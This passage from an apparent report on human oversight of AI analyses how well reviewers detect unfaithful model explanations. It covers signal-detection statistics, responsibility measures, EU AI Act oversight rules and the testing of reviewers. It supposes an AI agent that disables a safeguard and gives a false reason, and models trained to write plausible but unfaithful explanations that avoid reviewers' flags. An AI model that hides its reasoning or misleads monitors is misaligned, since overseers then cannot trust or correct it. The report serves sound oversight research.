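*d*′<sub>group</sub> = *d*′ √(*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers reach 0.95 instead of 1.35. Even an unlimited number would reach only 1.10, which two independent reviewers could match.

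The gain disappears for explanations whose text contains no evidence of unfaithfulness. Suppose 43% of unfaithful explanations have a sign that everyone notices, and the other 57% read exactly like faithful ones. A reviewer who also flags 30% of explanations without a sign at random would still catch 60% of the unfaithful explanations. Three such reviewers, with any flag counting, would catch 80% instead of 94%. They would flag 66% of the unfaithful explanations without a sign, but only by chance, since they would flag the same share of faithful ones. Requiring all three to agree would work better here, catching 44% of unfaithful explanations while falsely flagging only 3% of faithful ones, because the reviewers would agree about the visible signs but seldom about their random suspicions. No voting rule could separate the unfaithful explanations without a sign from faithful ones.

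Real readers also share misconceptions. When Levy and colleagues asked people which step in a trace mattered, the most common answer was right for only 40% of the questions. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they see different evidence, such as a rerun without a suspicious line in the prompt, than if they read the same text.

### Many explanations from one system

Errors are more likely to cancel out when A judges different explanations. A will flag about 60% of a system's explanations if all of them are unfaithful and about 30% if all of them are faithful. A statistical test can tell these rates apart even though A is often wrong about individual explanations.

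For a test that wrongly accuses a faithful system 5% of the time and detects an unfaithful one 80% of the time, the approximate number of reviews is

*n* = [(1.645 √(*F*(1 − *F*)) + 0.84 √(*H*(1 − *H*))) / (*H* − *F*)]²

where *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve for 5% and 80%. With A's rates, the top of the fraction is 0.754 + 0.412 = 1.166. Dividing by 0.3 and squaring gives about 15 reviews. The organisation would raise the alarm at eight or more flags, which a faithful system would produce 5% of the time and an unfaithful one 79% of the time.

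A reviewer with a *d*′ of 0.15, the value from Levy and colleagues' test, would need about 450 reviews. Depending on the criterion, that would be about 430 for an unbiased reviewer and about 460 for one with A's false-alarm rate. The 0.15 is used here only as an example of a very weak reviewer, because it doesn't measure the ability to detect unfaithfulness.

The calculation assumes that every explanation is unfaithful. If only a share *q* are unfaithful, the difference between the two flag rates shrinks to *q*(*H* − *F*), and the number of reviews needed grows roughly with 1/*q*². The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 30%.

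| Share of explanations that are unfaithful | Reviews needed, *d*′ = 0.78 | Reviews needed, *d*′ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 460 |
| 50% | 61 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 45,000 |
| 5% | 5,800 | 180,000 |

Repeated review can therefore expose a system that nearly always conceals how it works, but it finds occasional faults slowly. The unfaithfulness rates estimated earlier from Arcuschin and colleagues' results were about 3 to 7% of explanations for GPT-4o-mini and far lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the bottom row may be closer to ordinary use than the top row.

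These tests also require knowing the false-alarm rate beforehand. Suppose a faithful system writes slightly awkward explanations, and reviewers flag 35% of them instead of 30%. The 15-review test would wrongly classify the system as unfaithful 11% of the time. The 460-review test for the weaker reviewer would do so about 75% of the time, because the five-point error is almost as large as the difference the test is designed to detect. An organisation could estimate the false-alarm rate from explanations it knows to be faithful, but it would need about 33 of these and 33 from the system being tested for A, and about 930 of each for the weaker reviewer.

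Reviews must also be independent, and the hit rate must stay constant. Fifteen explanations that answer variants of one question may all look convincing for the same reason. A reviewer who tires during the session will flag fewer of the later ones and could miss a fault.

None of this helps with a single decisive case. Suppose an AI agent disables a safeguard once and gives a harmless but false reason. A has a 40% chance of missing it, however many sound explanations A has read before. An organisation can correct a habitual fault and re-examine old decisions once it discovers the fault, but it may be unable to recover from a single destructive action that it missed. For such actions, it needs to test the particular explanation or have a safeguard that works even if the explanation is false.

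### How much a reviewer adds to a more capable system

Reviewers may also contribute little because the system is already much better than they are at the underlying decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's contribution as the share of the outcome that the system's verdict doesn't determine:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

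Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rather than the hit rate. *Y* is the system's verdict and *Z* is the action that follows. If people always carry out the verdict, knowing *Y* removes all uncertainty about *Z*, and the human share is 0. If the action has no connection to the verdict, the share is 1.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with a person who can approve or stop each attack. They assume that the person and the system use unrelated evidence and the same values for the outcomes. They also assume that the person knows how reliable the system is and combines both sources of evidence optimally. In the main calculation, 20% of objects are targets, and the sensitivities range from 0.6 to 3.

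| Sensitivity of the system compared with the person's | Human share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly all |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to 0 |

In Cecil and colleagues' hiring experiments, people judging without advice were right about 68% of the time (*d*′ = 0.95). The advice was right 75% of the time (*d*′ = 1.35). The ratio of the two *d*′ values was only 1.4, so people had a good deal to contribute. Someone who combined their own evidence perfectly with a graded score from a system of that quality would be right about 80% of the time, if the two kinds of evidence were independent. If the system had been right 90% of the time (*d*′ = 2.56), the ratio would have been 2.7, and the same perfect combination would have raised accuracy only from 90% to 91.4%.

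These figures concern decisions about applicants, not the detection of unfaithful explanations. The model's assumption of separate evidence is optimistic for someone who reviews explanations, because much of what the reviewer knows about the case may come from the system, and an unfaithful explanation can distort that knowledge.

A larger human share isn't necessarily an improvement, because it measures how much the person influences the decisions, not whether the decisions get better. A person who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. If a system flagged a fifth of cases and a reviewer reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, the reviewer's share would be 37%, even though the reversals would make the decisions worse.

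People who weigh errors differently from the system's designers should rely on it less. Douer and Meyer calculate that, when the system is three times as sensitive as the person, the human share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if their criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. Reviewers therefore have a real role when a supplier has tuned its system to avoid false alarms but misses would do far more harm to the people affected. However, an organisation should first ask whether it could simply change the system's threshold.

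Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". People may get the blame for outcomes they could hardly influence, and those who notice how little they contribute may lose motivation or interfere too much. In their model, it makes no difference whether a person must approve each action or can only stop it, because both arrangements use the same information. But the model leaves out time and effort, and people may well block fewer actions when they have to step in than when their approval is required.

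The share is an average over many decisions, so it can't determine responsibility for one past event. Douer and Meyer (2023) propose other measures for this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They describe how the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of over $2 billion in 2011 after unauthorised trading. Its internal systems had given a warning earlier, but nobody acted on it, and the chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring that warning was unreasonable depends partly on what else the staff knew and how often such warnings were false.

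One of the measures compares the reviewer's beliefs at the time with the beliefs that the system's information alone would have produced. If the reviewer had no other information, the two are identical and the measure is zero. Another measure compares the expected value of the reviewer's action with that of the best action available. A reviewer could get the highest possible score on that measure and still miss an unfaithful explanation, for example if such explanations were rare and false alarms were harmful. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless.

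### What the EU AI Act requires

Lawmakers have nevertheless made human oversight a central safeguard. *Article 14* of the amended EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret output correctly, and override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools but sets no standard for the faithfulness of explanations and no minimum rate for detecting unfaithful ones.

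The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety law. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

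Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) is that awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. A provider might treat the duty as met by adding a warning to the instructions. The experiments on advice suggest that this could achieve little, since Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction made hardly any difference and doctors with 20 hours of training still followed flawed recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that actually make automation bias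 less likely.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think it could plausibly be read to include such a duty.

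Reducing overseers' reliance on AI could create excessive distrust. If warnings lead overseers to reject more output without judging it better, they have shifted the overseers' criterion without improving their sensitivity. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may prefer this error, since the Act singles out excessive reliance on AI and doesn't mention excessive distrust. But wrongly rejecting an applicant against the system's advice also harms that applicant.

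Enforcement is difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. A reviewer who missed an unfaithful explanation may have trusted the system too much, or read carefully and found no evidence of the problem. Investigators would need to examine many decisions, or have an expert assess the working conditions, including timestamps that show how long each review took.

People may also disagree about the correct outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that treats hiring as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but an overseer could still reasonably consider the process fair. Faithfulness is harder to assess, because investigators can calculate a selection rate from the records but usually can't tell from a transcript whether an explanation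 was faithful.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and has a stop button, which is cheap but doesn't show that the overseer detects anything. A reviewer with a *d*′ of zero could meet both requirements. Researchers can instead measure whether overseers catch bad outputs, but that takes money and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. The paper suggests using experiments where a checklist gives unclear results. Experiments should be the norm for oversight that depends on reading explanations, because no item on such a checklist shows whether a reader can recognise an unfaithful explanation.

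The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) applies a stricter test and counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The Act itself contains one numerical rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Either person can therefore block the action. If both reviewers had A's rates and their errors were independent, they would stop 84% of wrong identifications but also 51% of right ones. A's rates are for explanations, not faces, so this is only an illustration of why the number of reviewers alone can't establish that oversight works.

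### The case for keeping human review

Low detection rates don't make human review pointless. Review can still catch gross faults, deter bad practice and give someone responsibility for the decision.

The evidence that human overseers can detect faults is strongest for obvious ones. Participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment located 95.5% of planted errors in plain step-by-step traces, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites cases in which operators identified automated systems' mistakes. A reviewer who stops an obviously contradictory loan decision is useful even if they miss the next unfaithful explanation. But success with obvious errors doesn't show that reviewers can detect unfaithful explanations that contain no visible error.

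Even a mediocre reviewer could deter unfaithful explanations if flags have consequences. Suppose a supplier's explanations are all unfaithful and the organisation reruns the system for every explanation that reviewer A flags. After five independent reviews, there is a 99% chance that at least one explanation has triggered a rerun. A supplier that knows this has a reason to fix the problem first. Without the reruns, flags are a weak deterrent, because A would also flag at least one of five explanations from a faithful system 83% of the time. Developers may also train models to avoid flags, which a model can do by writing more plausible explanations without making them more faithful.

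Naming a responsible person gives people affected by a decision someone to question and gives that person a reason to take care. But Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and intend to do the job properly. They regard the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility. A reviewer who cannot recognise an unfaithful explanation lacks the necessary knowledge. By this standard, holding that reviewer responsible for missing it would be unfair, and it could also protect the organisation that designed the oversight arrangement from blame.

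Review can be one layer among several. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues recommend this in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, where they describe oversight as dependent on other measures against risk. This is a better defence of review than claiming that reviewers verify explanations. If 5% of explanations are unfaithful, A's approval lowers the probability that a given explanation is unfaithful from 5% to 2.9%. That benefit is modest, and removing another safeguard because a reviewer has approved the explanation would be a mistake.

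### Testing reviewers before relying on them

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers spot unfaithful explanations reliably enough by testing them on examples whose faithfulness it has established by other means, such as planting hints or rerunning the model with altered prompts. The test should include unfaithful explanations that lead to right answers and faithful accounts of mistaken reasoning. Otherwise, reviewers could score well just by checking the answers.

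Peh and colleagues developed a safeguard for tests in which people work with AI. Before using a question, they measure how well someone could do by just submitting the AI's own answer. They recommend measuring the most successful shortcut rather than the most obvious one, and measuring again when the model changes. Tests of reviewers could include the same check. If flagging every wrong answer, or every unusually long explanation, achieves a *d*′ of 0.7, a reviewer who scores 0.78 has shown almost no ability beyond that shortcut.

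A test of overseers should include the same share of unfaithful explanations as their ordinary work, because people change how readily they flag a target when targets are rare. If 5% of explanations are unfaithful, a test needs 2,000 explanations to include 100 unfaithful ones. At 52 seconds each, the time Levy and colleagues' participants took per question, reading them would take 29 hours. If only 1% are unfaithful, it would take 144 hours.

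A cheaper approach is to measure sensitivity in a test with equal numbers of both kinds, and then estimate the false-alarm rate from the reviewer's flags in ordinary work. If sensitivity stays the same, the expected hit rate at work is

*H*<sub>work</sub> = Φ(*d*′<sub>test</sub> + *z*(*F*<sub>work</sub>))

where Φ is the inverse of *z*. If A's false-alarm rate fell from 30% in the test to 20% at work, A's expected hit rate would fall from 60% to 47%. The organisation should check this prediction by hiding some known unfaithful explanations in the normal workload, few enough to keep them rare. If A catches far fewer than 47%, A is probably skimming or losing attention during the working day.

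The results should give hits and false alarms separately, with the number of cases each is based on. The next table shows how precise a test of A would be if A scored exactly 60% and 30%.

| Cases of each kind | 95% interval for hits | 95% interval for false alarms | 95% interval for *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–78% | 15–52% | 0.0–1.6 |
| 50 | 46–72% | 19–44% | 0.3–1.3 |
| 100 | 50–69% | 22–40% | 0.4–1.1 |
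| 400 | 55–65% | 26–35% | 0.6–1.0 |

With twenty cases of each kind, an organisation can barely distinguish A from someone with no ability. With a hundred, it can establish that A has some ability, but not whether that ability is slight or fairly good. A decision that depends on the exact rates needs several hundred, though an organisation that only wants to know how its reviewers perform on average can combine their results.

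These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Peh and colleagues note that in performance tests, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they are given, and that questions about the same material are not independent. Suppose a test of 100 explanations contains ten about each of ten topics, and judgements within a topic have a correlation of 0.2. The test is only as informative as about 36 independent cases, because 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 35.7. Doubling the number of topics would add more information than doubling the number of explanations per topic.

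With the usual half-case correction for rates of 0 or 1, the *d*′ for a perfect score depends on the length of the test. A reviewer with 25 hits out of 25 and no false alarms out of 25 has a corrected *d*′ of 4.1, but a perfect score on 100 cases of each kind gives 5.2. Organisations should therefore report the uncorrected counts too and not rank reviewers by corrected scores from tests of different lengths. A reviewer who catches all 25 unfaithful explanations may also have a substantial miss rate, since someone who misses 11% of them would catch 25 in a row about 5% of the time.

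If several people will review each explanation, the organisation should test them on the same cases and count how often they miss the same unfaithful explanations. If two reviewers each miss 40% of unfaithful explanations and their errors are independent, 16% will get past both. If 35% get past both, adding the second reviewer raises the detection rate only from 60% to 65%, and the organisation would do better to give that reviewer different evidence.

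The organisation needs to repeat the test when it changes the model. A newer model may write smoother explanations, without the contradictions that reviewers learned to spot in the old model's explanations.
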